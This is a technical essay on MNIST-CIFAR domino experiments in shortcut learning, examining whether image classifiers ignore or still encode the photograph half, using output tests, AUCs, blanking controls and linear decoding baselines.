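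The preprint has the same heading, so comparing versions doesn't settle whether the heading is a labelling error. The evaluation code would settle it, because it would show which half Shah and colleagues replaced and which label they kept. Without that check, an error is probable but not certain. If the figures are MNIST-randomized accuracies, the earlier formula implies that the adversarially trained networks followed the digit on essentially all conflicting images, as the ordinary networks did.

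## What output tests can miss

The trained networks' answers follow the digit even when the photograph contradicts it. Shah and colleagues make the stronger claim that the networks are invariant to the photograph. Unchanged answers alone don't establish this, because an answer depends only on which class has the higher score. If the digit affects the scores much more than the photograph does, the photograph could change the scores on every image without changing any answer.

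### A network that uses the photograph weakly

The example below is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let $d$ be $+1$ for a one and $-1$ for a zero, and let $p$ be $+1$ for a truck and $-1$ for an automobile. Suppose a network computes a single logit, whose sign decides the answer:

$$z = A\,d + b\,p + s\,\varepsilon.$$

The constants $A$ and $b$ set the influence of the digit and the photograph. The last term is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. It stands for everything that varies between images of the same two classes, such as handwriting and camera angle.

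Suppose the MNIST half moves the logit by $A = 50s$ and the CIFAR half moves it by $b = 2s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average logit is $-52s$ for a zero above an automobile and $-48s$ for a zero above a truck. The network answers −1 in both cases, and the noise would have to be 48 standard deviations from its mean to change the second answer. CIFAR-randomized accuracy is therefore 100% and MNIST-randomized accuracy is 50%, the same as if the network ignored the CIFAR half ($b = 0$).

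Yet this network's logit separates automobiles from trucks well among images with the same digit. For images with a zero, a cut-off at $-50s$ would correctly classify $\Phi(b/s) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That is better than GoogLeNet's 95.4% on the photographs alone. Someone who saw only the two randomized accuracies would conclude that the network had learned nothing about the photographs.

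The photograph's influence could be even larger without changing either accuracy. With $b = 20s$, the digit would still outweigh every conflicting photograph by about $30s$. An effect of that size would be visible in the logit plots, because randomizing the photographs would move half of the logits for class +1 from about $70s$ to about $30s$. With $b = 2s$, they move only from $52s$ to $48s$, which a reader could easily miss on an axis that covers more than $100s$ to show both classes.

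The example assumes that the network adds separate contributions from the two halves. Kirichenko and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The sum of the network's logits for the bird alone and the background alone closely approximated its logits for the full image. Domino networks may behave differently, because this network had first been trained on a large collection of photographs and it used both parts of the image. But the result shows that an additive logit is a realistic possibility.

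### What the AUC would show

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can detect weak use of the CIFAR half. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen truck image scores higher than a randomly chosen automobile image.

In the MNIST-randomized test, the digits are unrelated to the photographs. With probability 1/4, the truck has a one above it and the automobile has a zero, so the truck scores higher. With probability 1/4 the digits are the other way round, and the truck scores lower. In the remaining half of cases the digits match and $A$ cancels out. The difference between the two scores then has mean $2b$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the truck scores higher with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,b/s)$. Altogether,

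$$\text{MNIST-randomized ROC AUC} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right).$$

This is 0.50 when $b = 0$, 0.53 when $b$ is about $0.11s$, and 0.749 when $b = 2s$. It cannot exceed 0.75 while the digit dominates, because a quarter of the comparisons are always wrong.

Shah and colleagues use the precision-recall AUC, whose ceiling is different, at about 0.80, so the formula only illustrates what their highest values, around 0.53, might mean. The two AUCs are close for effects this weak, and the same model gives a precision-recall AUC of 0.53 when $b$ is about $0.10s$. Such a network would have learned very little about the photographs. Its logit would identify the vehicle correctly only about 54% of the time, even with the best cut-off for each digit.

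The excess over 0.50 may also be sampling noise. If the scores are uninformative, the ROC AUC has a standard error of about 0.013 on 2,000 images and 0.006 on 10,000. A value of 0.53 would be a little over two standard errors above chance on the smaller test and about five on the larger. Averaging several training runs would not necessarily reduce this noise. Networks that all use the digit would produce nearly the same outputs, so if they were tested on the same redrawn test set, they would have most of their sampling error in common.

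The reported AUCs rule out anything like $b = 2s$ in this model, which the accuracies alone could not do. The replications by Zhang and colleagues and by Yunis report no AUCs, so they cannot rule it out in the same way.

### The controls compared

Researchers can interfere with one half of an image in several ways, and some detect weak use better than others. The table applies these methods to the model above, again with $A = 50s$. For the black digit half, it assumes that the network treats an empty top half as a faint one, with $d = 0.5$.

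| Control and measurement | $b = 0$ | $b = 0.11s$ | $b = 2s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the photograph: accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redraw the digit: accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Redraw the digit: ROC AUC | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Mismatch the halves: answers that match the photograph | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black out the digit half: accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Use a perfectly ambiguous digit: accuracy | 50% | 54% | 98% |
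| Keep the digit, replace automobile with truck: average change in logit | 0 | $0.22s$ | $4s$ |

Mismatching the halves is a good way to test which one determines the network's output when they indicate different classes, and the worst-group accuracy of Kirichenko and colleagues depends on this test. But a score of 0% only shows that the photograph never outweighs the digit, which could happen whether the network ignores the photograph or uses it but always gives the digit more weight.

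When the digit is ambiguous, the photograph may determine the network's answer. To test this, an experimenter could gradually blend a picture of a zero into a picture of a one. The network's logit starts negative and ends positive, so some blend must give a logit of 0. The experimenter could then keep the digit at that blend and check whether trucks raise the logit and automobiles lower it.

The blend would have to be precise. If $A = 50s$, a leftover digit signal of 0.04 is as strong as a photograph with $b = 2s$. The crossing point also differs between networks, so the experimenter would need to find it for each one by averaging the logit over many photographs of both classes. A ready-made blur such as the average digit in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* would probably not be neutral enough.

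This control could also detect a case that the additive model leaves out, in which a network uses the photograph only when the digit is unclear. The network's logits would then not change with the photograph on ordinary domino images, and every test with a clear digit would correctly show no influence. Whether the photograph counts as "unused" depends on whether the claim is about the images in the dataset or the function the network has learned.

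### Changing the photograph under a fixed digit

The most direct test of invariance is to keep a digit, change the photograph beneath it and compare the two logits. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, build such a comparison into their definition of simplicity bias. They combine the part of one input that the network supposedly uses with the rest of another input, and require approximately the same output as for the first input. Their definition concerns a small number of directions in the input, but the same comparison works for the two halves of a domino:

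$$f(\text{digit}_1, \text{photograph}_2) \approx f(\text{digit}_1, \text{photograph}_1).$$

Invariance to the photograph is a stricter condition than overlap between two distributions of logits. Suppose $b = 0$ but all the noise in the model comes from the photograph, perhaps because the network responds to brightness. Changing the photograph would then change nearly every logit but leave the distribution of logits the same. The AUC would be 0.50, because brightness in this example is unrelated to the class. Shah and colleagues' plots and AUCs would therefore both miss the effect. The network's output would depend on the photograph, even though the network would not be using it to recognise trucks.

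Paired comparisons are also more sensitive. Suppose an experimenter shows each of 1,000 digits once with an automobile and once with a truck, for 2,000 images in total. With $b = 0.11s$, the average difference within a pair is $0.22s$, with a standard error of about $0.045s$. The effect is almost five standard errors from zero, compared with a little over two for the MNIST-randomized AUC on the same number of images. Any noise from the handwriting cancels within each pair, which would improve the test further.

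Calculating the AUC separately for zeros and for ones gives most of this gain without any new images. At $b = 0.11s$, the AUC would be 0.56 within each digit. The AUC for the whole test is lower because half of its comparisons are between images with different digits, and the digit determines the order in those comparisons.

The approximate sign in the definition needs a scale. In the example, a change of $4s$ is only 4% of the distance between the average logits of zeros and ones, so the logits might be considered "approximately the same". But the change is four times the spread among images of the same two classes. An experimenter should therefore report the change relative to both, and separately for zeros and ones, because effects with opposite signs could cancel in the average.

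It also helps to compare two kinds of swap. Replacing one truck with another shows how much the logit responds to the details of a photograph, and replacing an automobile with a truck shows the combined effect of those details and the class. At $b = 2s$, if all the noise came from the photograph, the average squared change would be $2s^2$ for the first swap and $18s^2$ for the second. If the two averages were equal, the network would be responding to the photographs with no sign that it distinguishes automobiles from trucks.

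### A black top half may look like a one

Kirichenko and colleagues object to blanking because a network may treat an empty top half as a one, but the same objection applies to their own core-only test. In the table above, the empty half contributes $25s$ to every logit. With $b = 2s$, the network therefore labels every image "truck" and gets half of them right, although its logit contains nearly all the information about the vehicle. Low core-only accuracy therefore does not show that the network has learned nothing about the photographs. High accuracy for both classes is much better evidence that it has learned something, since the empty half is the same in every image and carries no information about which vehicle is below it.

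The problem comes mostly from using accuracy. In the additive model, an identical top half shifts every logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the order of the scores. AUC depends only on that order, so on blanked images it would be $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,b/s)$, or 0.998 when $b = 2s$, regardless of the size of the shift. Adding an AUC to the core-only test would answer most of the objection, but it would not address the possibility that a network processes photographs differently when the top half is unlike anything in its training data.

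Blanking and mismatching can give very different results, as they did on the Waterbirds dataset. When each kind of bird always appeared on its usual background in training, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on a test set with every combination of bird and background. On birds against plain grey, it reached 94%. A researcher who had seen only the first figure would have badly underestimated how well the network could classify the bird alone. The network's earlier training on other photographs probably contributed to the 94%, so the result doesn't carry over to domino networks, which started from random weights.

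### Unnatural combinations

Redrawing a half has a different drawback in that it creates pairings that never occur in training. Statisticians have the same concern about permutation tests, which shuffle one variable across a dataset and measure how much worse a model's predictions become. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, warn that shuffling can create "impossible data", such as children who are retired. A model has to extrapolate to such cases, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies this extrapolation as a significant source of error and finds that the bias depends on the learning method and on how the variables are related.

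Extrapolation makes some results harder to interpret than others. If accuracy falls on unnatural images, the cause might be their strangeness rather than the loss of information. But CIFAR-randomized accuracy did not fall, even though half of the redrawn images were combinations the networks had never seen. The fall in MNIST-randomized accuracy to 50% is also hard to explain as confusion, because the networks gave the digit's class on essentially all of the conflicting images rather than answering at random.

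A network might still use the photograph when the halves agree and ignore it when they conflict. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend restricted permutations, which keep the shuffled data realistic by preserving the relationships between variables. For domino images, that would mean replacing each photograph only with one that could naturally appear below the same digit.

But in the original dataset a zero always appears above an automobile, so a restricted redraw could only replace one automobile with another. It would never change the class of the photograph, and so it could not show whether the network uses that class. Half the average squared change in the logit is one of the measures that Borgonovo and colleagues discuss. In the additive model with all the noise coming from the photograph, it equals

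$$b^2 + s^2 \ \text{ for a free redraw}, \qquad s^2 \ \text{ for a restricted redraw}.$$

Only the free redraw depends on $b$. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the free measure is zero exactly when the model's output does not depend on the variable, which is the invariance that Shah and colleagues claim. When the digit always matches the photograph in training, experimenters must use unfamiliar combinations to separate the influence of the two classes. The problem is less severe when the digit matches only 95% or 99% of the time, because training then includes some conflicting combinations.

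Researchers can at least check how unfamiliar the altered images are. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a test that compares the extrapolation caused by shuffling each variable with the extrapolation caused by shuffling one that is independent by construction. The test needs this baseline because even harmless shuffling moves data points somewhat. For domino images, swapping photographs within a class could provide a similar baseline. An experimenter could compare the network's internal features after swaps within and between classes, but a large difference might mean either that the combination is unfamiliar or that the network has recognised the vehicle.

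### Could the network have learned the other half?

Morwani and colleagues' definition also requires high accuracy from a separate model trained only on the part of the input that the first model ignores. GoogLeNet meets this requirement for the original dominoes, but only on photographs without a digit above them.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, ran the control in the full image format. They extended the domino idea to collages of four blocks, each with one of two classes:

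- a zero or one from MNIST
- a zero or one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers
- a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST
- an automobile or truck from CIFAR-10.

All four blocks predict the label in the main training set of 51,200 collages. Each of the four test sets has 10,240 collages and leaves one block predictive while randomizing the other three. Teney and colleagues also built four training sets with only one predictive block and the other three randomized, and trained the same kind of network on each. The top row of the table below gives the resulting accuracies, which estimate the best this network can do with each block. The other rows come from networks trained with all four blocks predictive, and give the best model's accuracy on each test set.

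| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training, 32 models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Dropout, 32 models | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| 96 models trained to differ | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

With ordinary training, the networks scored at chance on the CIFAR block, although the same architecture could reach 68.7%, so inability to learn the block can't explain the whole gap. The last row shows that the test sets can also detect when a model uses the CIFAR block. Teney and colleagues trained the models in that row together, penalizing any two that responded to the same input changes, and at least one learned to use the block.

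Teney and colleagues write that models trained with the usual regularizers never perform above chance on the three harder blocks, but the accuracy with dropout is 54.9% on CIFAR. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point on a test set of this size, so 54.9% is almost ten standard errors above chance. Choosing the best of 32 models inflates the figure somewhat, though probably not by that much. The dropout models seem to have made some use of the harder blocks. For CIFAR, their gain over chance was about a quarter of what was attainable (4.9 points out of 18.7).

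The 68.7% is low because the network was small and its images lacked detail. It had two hidden layers of 16 units each and saw the whole collage in greyscale at 16 by 16 pixels, or 8 by 8 per block. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that this removes a lot of visual detail, especially from the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR blocks, and also uses a 32 by 32 version. The bound therefore applies to that network and resolution. A convolutional network with full-size colour photographs should do much better.

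The collages also come in a two-block version with only MNIST and CIFAR images, according to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Collages dataset*. It would be easy to run the same control on full-size colour dominoes with each of the four networks that Shah and colleagues used.

Such a bound measures what a network can learn from the photographs, which may differ from what a trained network uses. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* discusses measuring a variable's importance by shuffling it and retraining, so that the new model never has to extrapolate. On the original dominoes, this would probably make both halves look unimportant. A network retrained with shuffled photographs could still be nearly perfect by using the digits, while one retrained with shuffled digits could learn the photographs and might lose only about five points of accuracy, if GoogLeNet's result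 is a guide. Yet randomizing the digits for a network that is already trained lowers its accuracy by about 50 points.

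## Whether the network still encodes the CIFAR half

A network can encode information about the CIFAR image without using it to classify the domino. Output tests can't detect this information, because the output shows only what the last layer does with the internal features.

An imaginary network with two internal features shows how this can happen. Let $d$ and $p$ stand for the classes of the digit and the photograph, each $+1$ or $-1$ as before, and let $\varepsilon$ be standard normal noise. Suppose

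$$h_1 = 50\,d, \qquad h_2 = 2p + \varepsilon, \qquad z = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2.$$

The logit $z$ doesn't depend on the photograph, so the network would pass even the strictest output test, in which an experimenter changes the photograph while keeping the digit fixed. But the sign of $h_2$ gives the right vehicle $\Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$ of the time. Shah and colleagues' claim of invariance would therefore hold for this network's output but not its features.

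Kirichenko and colleagues argue that networks trained on data with a misleading shortcut often still encode the information that the shortcut lets them ignore. Their evidence is that the CIFAR image's class can be decoded from the networks' internal features.

### How decoding works

The experimenter freezes the trained network, records its last list of internal features, $h$, for new images whose halves are unrelated, and fits a logistic regression classifier to them. The classifier estimates the probability of a truck as

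$$P(\text{truck} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}},$$

and fitting it means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. It can't create new features. It can only put new weights on the ones that the frozen network already computes.

The network's own logit is also a weighted sum of these features, so the classifier could in principle learn the network's original weights. If no weighted sum of the features separates trucks from automobiles, the network's logit doesn't separate them either. Decoded accuracy at chance would therefore be good evidence that the network's answer doesn't depend on the vehicle's class. Accuracy above chance wouldn't show that the answer does depend on it, because decoding can succeed even when the network ignores the photograph, as in the example above.

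### Decoding at 100%, 99% and 95% correlation

Kirichenko and colleagues used ResNet-20, a small relative of the ResNet50 in the 2020 experiment. They started from random weights and trained for 500 epochs with SGD. For each correlation strength and each kind of bottom half (vehicles, clothing or handwritten digits), they report four measures:

- worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images
- core-only worst-group accuracy
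- decoded worst-group accuracy
- optimal accuracy, from a network that they trained and tested with the digit half black.

Optimal accuracy estimates the best accuracy achievable from the bottom half. Decoding used logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and tends to set many of them to zero.

At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% for every kind of bottom half, as we would expect if the network always followed the digit. This agrees with Shah and colleagues.

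At 99% and 95%, the networks did better on ordinary test images and better still on core-only images. Decoded accuracy was close to the optimum for all three kinds of bottom half, including the vehicles. One conflicting image in a hundred was enough for the network to learn features that separate automobiles from trucks nearly as well as those of a network trained without digits.

At 100% correlation, decoded accuracy stayed high for the handwritten digits and the clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues don't say the same of the vehicles. They conclude that the bottom half can be decoded with high accuracy if the correlation is below 100% or the gap in difficulty is smaller than in MNIST-CIFAR. This conclusion doesn't cover the original MNIST-CIFAR dominoes, where the correlation is 100%.

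Core-only accuracy would have given a less complete picture because it measures only the network's output. Across several domino pairs, *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports core-only accuracies above 98% when the top half is harder to learn than the bottom half and close to 50% when the top half is easier. Apart from the objection to blanking, a score of 50% doesn't show whether the frozen features still separate the two classes.

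### A network trained only on digits

Decoded accuracy could be high even if the network learned nothing from the bottom half during training. A convolutional network applies the same filters to both halves, so a filter that detects the edge of a pen stroke will also respond to the edge of a truck. The features could therefore differ between vehicles even if training never rewarded the network for telling them apart.

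To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone. They then retrained its last layer on balanced dominoes, using the same procedure as for decoding. The resulting accuracy is the transfer baseline:

| Bottom half | Transfer baseline | Decoded accuracy at 100% correlation | Decoded accuracy at 99% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 or 9 | 92.5% | about 99% | above the baseline |
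| Coat or dress | 92.1% | comparable to the baseline | above the baseline |
| Automobile or truck | 61.4% | comparable to the baseline | above the baseline |

The clothing row shows why the baseline is needed. Decoded accuracy was above 90%, but it was about as high for a network trained only on zeros and ones, so it is not strong evidence that the network learned to recognise coats and dresses.

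For automobiles and trucks at 100% correlation, the baseline removes most of the evidence for a hidden representation. The features carry some information about the vehicle, since the worst-group accuracy of 61.4% is above chance. But training with photographs that predicted the label gave little or no improvement over training on digits alone. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the two results only as "comparable", so a gain of a few points is possible. If the test set contains 2,000 images, or 500 per group, an accuracy near 61% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

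The row for 7 and 9 has the best evidence that the network learned a feature and then ignored it. With its original last layer, the network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but decoding had a worst-group error of about 1%, compared with 7.5% for the digit-only network. This result doesn't carry over to MNIST-CIFAR, because a 7 and a 9 are much easier to tell apart than an automobile and a truck.

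### Does this contradict the 2020 result?

Kirichenko and colleagues give two different answers on whether their results contradict those of Shah and colleagues. In the abstract, they write that networks often learn the core features "contrary to recent findings", and in the introduction they cite Shah and colleagues' paper as one source of those findings. In the section on dominoes, they write that their results "do not contradict [Shah and colleagues'] findings but provide new insights".

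The second description fits the domino evidence better. Both groups find that the network's answers follow the digit at 100% correlation. The decoding results are about internal features, and decoded accuracy for vehicles is high only at 99% and 95% correlation, which Shah and colleagues did not test. The abstract's phrase is easier to defend for the paper as a whole, because it covers many datasets where the shortcut is imperfect.

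Kirichenko and colleagues also write that "even in these most challenging cases" networks still represent information about the complex feature, and that decoding it gives high accuracy. For the original pairing of digits and vehicles, the first claim is true in the weak sense that decoding beats chance. The paper's transfer baseline gives no reason to think that this information comes from training on the photographs.

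They add that Shah and colleagues considered only accuracy on the original test data. In fact, the 2020 paper also used AUCs and logits, but these are output measures too, so it is still true that nobody had examined the features in MNIST-CIFAR.

### Which baselines a decoder needs

A network that has learned nothing about photographs can still score above chance, as the 61.4% shows, so chance is the wrong baseline for decoded accuracy. *The Rich and the Simple* retrains the last layer in the same way as Kirichenko and colleagues. It uses decoded worst-group accuracy at 95% correlation, which it describes as a better evaluation of how much of the core features the network has learned. But that score also includes whatever accuracy the classifier could have reached if the network had learned none of them.

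Three baselines would separate the possible sources of the information:

| Baseline network | How to make it | What a higher score than this baseline would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Keep the random starting weights | Random filters preserve enough of the photograph |
| Digit-only | Train on digits with no photograph | Features for digits happen to suit photographs |
| Unrelated photographs | Train on digits above photographs drawn at random | Exposure to photographs is enough, without a link to the label |

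Kirichenko and colleagues report the digit-only baseline but not the other two. The untrained-network baseline matters because even random filters respond differently to different images, and a classifier with enough features and examples can often find a useful pattern in those responses. Training could raise or lower the amount of readable information from this starting level.

The last baseline in the table, a network trained with unrelated photographs, would be the closest match to an ordinary domino network, because the two would differ only in whether the photograph predicted the label. The digit-only network, by contrast, never saw photographs and never had a reason to classify them. Training with unrelated photographs would also make the result for 7 and 9 more secure, because some of the improvement from 92% to 99% might come simply from seeing images with something in the bottom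 half.

In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) compared decoding before and after training a network on dominoes. The network started with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They varied the noise in each half and found that domino training improved decoding of the core feature when it was less noisy than the spurious feature, and worsened it when it was noisier. Respectable decoding accuracy in a trained network can therefore come entirely from its starting weights.

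They explain this with a simplified linear model. The label equals a core signal plus noise with standard deviation $\eta_{\text{core}}$, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation $\eta_{\text{spu}}$. The combination with the lowest training error puts a share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of its weight on the core feature and the rest on the spurious one. If the spurious feature is twice as noisy, the core share is 4/5. If it is half as noisy, the core share is only 1/5. Retraining the last layer can scale up a small core share, but this also scales up the noise from the spurious feature that comes mixed with it.

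When the core noise is smaller, Ye and colleagues prove that the test error after retraining is at most

$$1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

times the lowest possible error, plus a term that shrinks as training continues. With a spurious feature twice as noisy as the core one, the limit is 1.25 times the lowest possible error.

This fits the results of Kirichenko and colleagues at 99% and 95%. The photograph always matches the label there and the digit sometimes doesn't, so the model puts most of the weight on the photograph and predicts that decoding will work well. At 100%, both halves always match the label, so both noise terms are zero, the ratio is undefined and the model makes no prediction. A linear model also can't represent that trucks are harder to recognise than digits. So the theory helps explain why a few conflicting images make such a difference, but it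 does not settle the original case.

Testing a network that does use the photograph shows how much a decoder can find. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis decoded the CIFAR class from the middle layers of five of his early networks, which follow the digit, and five of the later ones, which use the photograph. Decoding was substantially worse from the early networks, so their middle layers contained less readable information about the photograph than the same kind of network can hold. This counts against the idea that an ordinary network learns the photograph fully and discards it only at the last step.

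### Ten classes, over the course of training

Tsoy and Konstantinov measured decoding throughout training, not only at the end. They trained a ResNet-18 on their ten-class dominoes for 256 epochs, with all the starting weights multiplied by 1/32 to match the small starting values their theory assumes.

At intervals, they ran the current network on the randomly combined test images, recorded its last-layer features and rescaled them to a common size. They then fitted logistic regression to predict the CIFAR classes from these features, using 7,500 of the 10,000 test images, and measured its accuracy on the other 2,500.

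Decoding the CIFAR class from the domino network's features gave at most about 45% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing and about 90% for the same network trained on plain CIFAR-10. Decoding the digit from the domino network's features gave about 99%.

The plain CIFAR-10 network's 90% isn't quite a fair upper limit for the decoder, because all of that network's layers were trained on tens of thousands of labelled photographs, while the decoder had only one trainable layer and 7,500 examples. This may explain part of the 45-point gap, but probably not most of it, since the decoder classified the digits almost perfectly with the same number of examples.

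The 45% also isn't evidence that the network learned to recognise animals and vehicles. Linear classifiers that work directly on CIFAR-10 pixels typically get around 40%, so 45% doesn't require sophisticated features. Decoded accuracy rises quickly at the start of training, and Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that even simple features learned from digits may suit photographs better than random ones do. They did not train a digit-only network, which would have tested this directly.

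Between epochs 64 and 256, the decoded accuracy fell by 8.13 percentage points, with a reported uncertainty of 0.80, which would leave it at about 37% or lower. This decline occurred when the logistic regression was fitted with a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, so the information was still present, but the regression's weights became about 50 times larger.

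Shrinking features would produce this pattern. If the part of a feature that varies with the photograph becomes 50 times smaller, the classifier needs a weight 50 times larger for it to have the same effect. The penalty that Tsoy and Konstantinov used grows with the square of the weights, so the penalty on that weight rises by a factor of 2,500, and the classifier may do better by ignoring the information. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the decline to simple features growing faster than the others.

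Whether the network still "encodes" the photograph late in training depends partly on the decoder. A classifier free to use very large weights can recover about as much at the end of training as in the middle, while one that must keep its weights moderate recovers less. Reports of decoded accuracy should state the weight penalty and use the same penalty and scaling for the baselines.

The size of the decline depended on the set-up in two variants. With ordinary starting weights, which are closer to the conditions of most domino experiments, the drop was 6.43 ± 2.43 points. When the digit had a 5% chance of not matching the photograph in training, the drop at the end disappeared, although the network still showed simplicity bias. This agrees with the contrast between 100% and 95% matching in Kirichenko and colleagues' results, on a different network and with five times as many classes.

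### Four classes and two digits

A result in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* at first seems to strongly support a hidden representation. Zhehang Du trained a ResNet-18 on images in which the digit was a misleading clue, but it could tell vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, compared with 98.30% for a network trained on plain photographs. Du concludes that the network still represents the core features at a higher level of abstraction.

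The construction of the dataset explains most of this. It has four classes, and each digit appears with two of them:

| Digit | Vehicle class | Animal class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | automobile | cat |
| 2 | truck | dog |

The digit always leaves a choice between a vehicle and an animal, which the network had to learn to make from the photograph. The 96.83% is its accuracy on that choice, measured from its answers without any decoding.

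The errors fit this account. When a test image combined a 1 with a photograph of a dog, the network almost always predicted "cat". Its overall accuracy was 49.24%, close to what we would expect if it always chose between the two classes the digit allowed, because the digit is the right one for half the test images.

A more informative part of the study concerns the distinctions that the digit made unnecessary, between automobiles and trucks and between cats and dogs. Du retrained the last layer on images with every combination of digit and photograph, and accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%. The network trained on plain photographs reached 87.75%. Dividing each accuracy by the matching vehicle-or-animal accuracy gives the share of correct answers among images whose broad type the network got right:

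| Network | Correct class | Correct type (vehicle or animal) | Correct class, given the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 49.24% | 96.83% | 50.9% |
| After retraining the last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% | 69.8% |
| Trained on plain photographs | 87.75% | 98.30% | 89.3% |

The final column isn't in the paper. Guessing within the right type would give 50%, so retraining achieved about half the possible gain. The features contain some information about distinctions the network didn't need to make.

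As with the transfer baseline, that information may be incidental. A network that learns to separate automobiles from cats needs features for wheels, windows and fur, and some of those will also differ between automobiles and trucks. To test whether the network encodes more than this incidental information, an experimenter could train a network only to tell vehicles from animals and then decode all four classes from it.

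The images also differ from ordinary dominoes in their layout. Du added the digit as a fourth colour channel to the photograph's three instead of stacking the two images, so both occupy the same positions and the network's first filters mix them. This might make the photograph easier or harder to recover, and the experiment has no stacked version for comparison.

### Features that respond to both halves

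In stacked dominoes, the network can keep the halves apart for longer. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied where they become mixed, using ten classes, a randomly initialised ResNet-18 and a digit that matched the label in 95% of training images. They replaced one half of an image with the corresponding half of another and measured how much a feature or output changed. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change after replacing the photograph and $E_{\text{spu}}$ is the change after replacing the digit, their score is the average over images of

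$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}} \times 100\%.$$

A network that ignores the photograph scores 0%, one that ignores the digit scores 100%, and one that responds equally to both scores 50%.

Before its final averaging step, a convolutional network holds a grid of values, called a feature map, for each feature. Chew and Wang found that most maps as a whole responded to both halves, with scores around 50%, but individual positions within a map often responded almost entirely to one half. The averaging step combines a map's positions into a single number, which then depends on both the digit and the photograph. Chew and Wang call such a feature entangled.

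This could explain the transfer baseline. If the network applies the same filter to the digit half and the photograph half and averages the results, a filter that learned to detect digits will still pass some information about the photograph to the last layer, whether or not that information is useful for the task.

Entanglement makes decoding harder but not impossible. Suppose two features are $10d + p$ and $10d - p$, each with its own small noise, where $d$ comes from the digit and $p$ from the photograph. Neither feature alone identifies the vehicle well, because the digit dominates both. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the digit and leaves $2p$ plus noise. If every feature mixed the halves in the same proportion, no weighted sum could cancel the digit and keep the photograph.

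Chew and Wang measured the score of the network's final output after several kinds of training, along with accuracy on test images whose halves conflicted:

| Training | Share of output change due to the photograph | Accuracy on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced images | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| Averaging step replaced by learned weighting, also trained on balanced images | 95.2% | 79.0% |

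A network that Chew and Wang trained with uninformative digits scored 95.6%, so the learned weighting removed nearly all of the digit's influence. Retraining the last layer alone removed only part of it. They conclude that entangled features limit what retraining can achieve.

These results don't directly test the claim of complete reliance on the digit. At 95% correlation, the ordinary network's output already responded more to the photograph than to the digit, so the network plainly uses both in this case. The score also counts any change in output, including changes caused by a photograph's colour or background rather than its class.

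In the last two rows, removing most of the digit's remaining influence raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 79.0%. Most of the errors that were left must have had another cause, such as features that describe the photograph poorly or the small set of 1,000 balanced images used for retraining.

### From encoded to used

Retraining the last layer shows most clearly why decoding can't show whether a network uses what it encodes. On dominoes with a 7 or 9 in the bottom half, at 100% correlation, the network of Kirichenko and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 0% with its original last layer and about 99% with a new last layer trained on the same frozen features. Decoded accuracy is the same for both networks because it depends only on the features they share, but the original network follows the top half and the retrained one follows the bottom half.

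The same reasoning applies to the digit. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the final layer changes how much each feature contributes to the prediction but does not make a spurious attribute any harder to decode. A decoder could therefore still recover the digit perfectly after retraining, even if the digit now contributed little to the prediction.

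For the last layer, use is easy to calculate. Let $\bar{h}_{\text{truck}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{auto}}$ be the average features for trucks and automobiles shown under the same digits, and let $w_{\text{out}}$ be the weights with which the network computes its logit. The average effect of the vehicle's class on the logit is

$$w_{\text{out}} \cdot \left(\bar{h}_{\text{truck}} - \bar{h}_{\text{auto}}\right).$$

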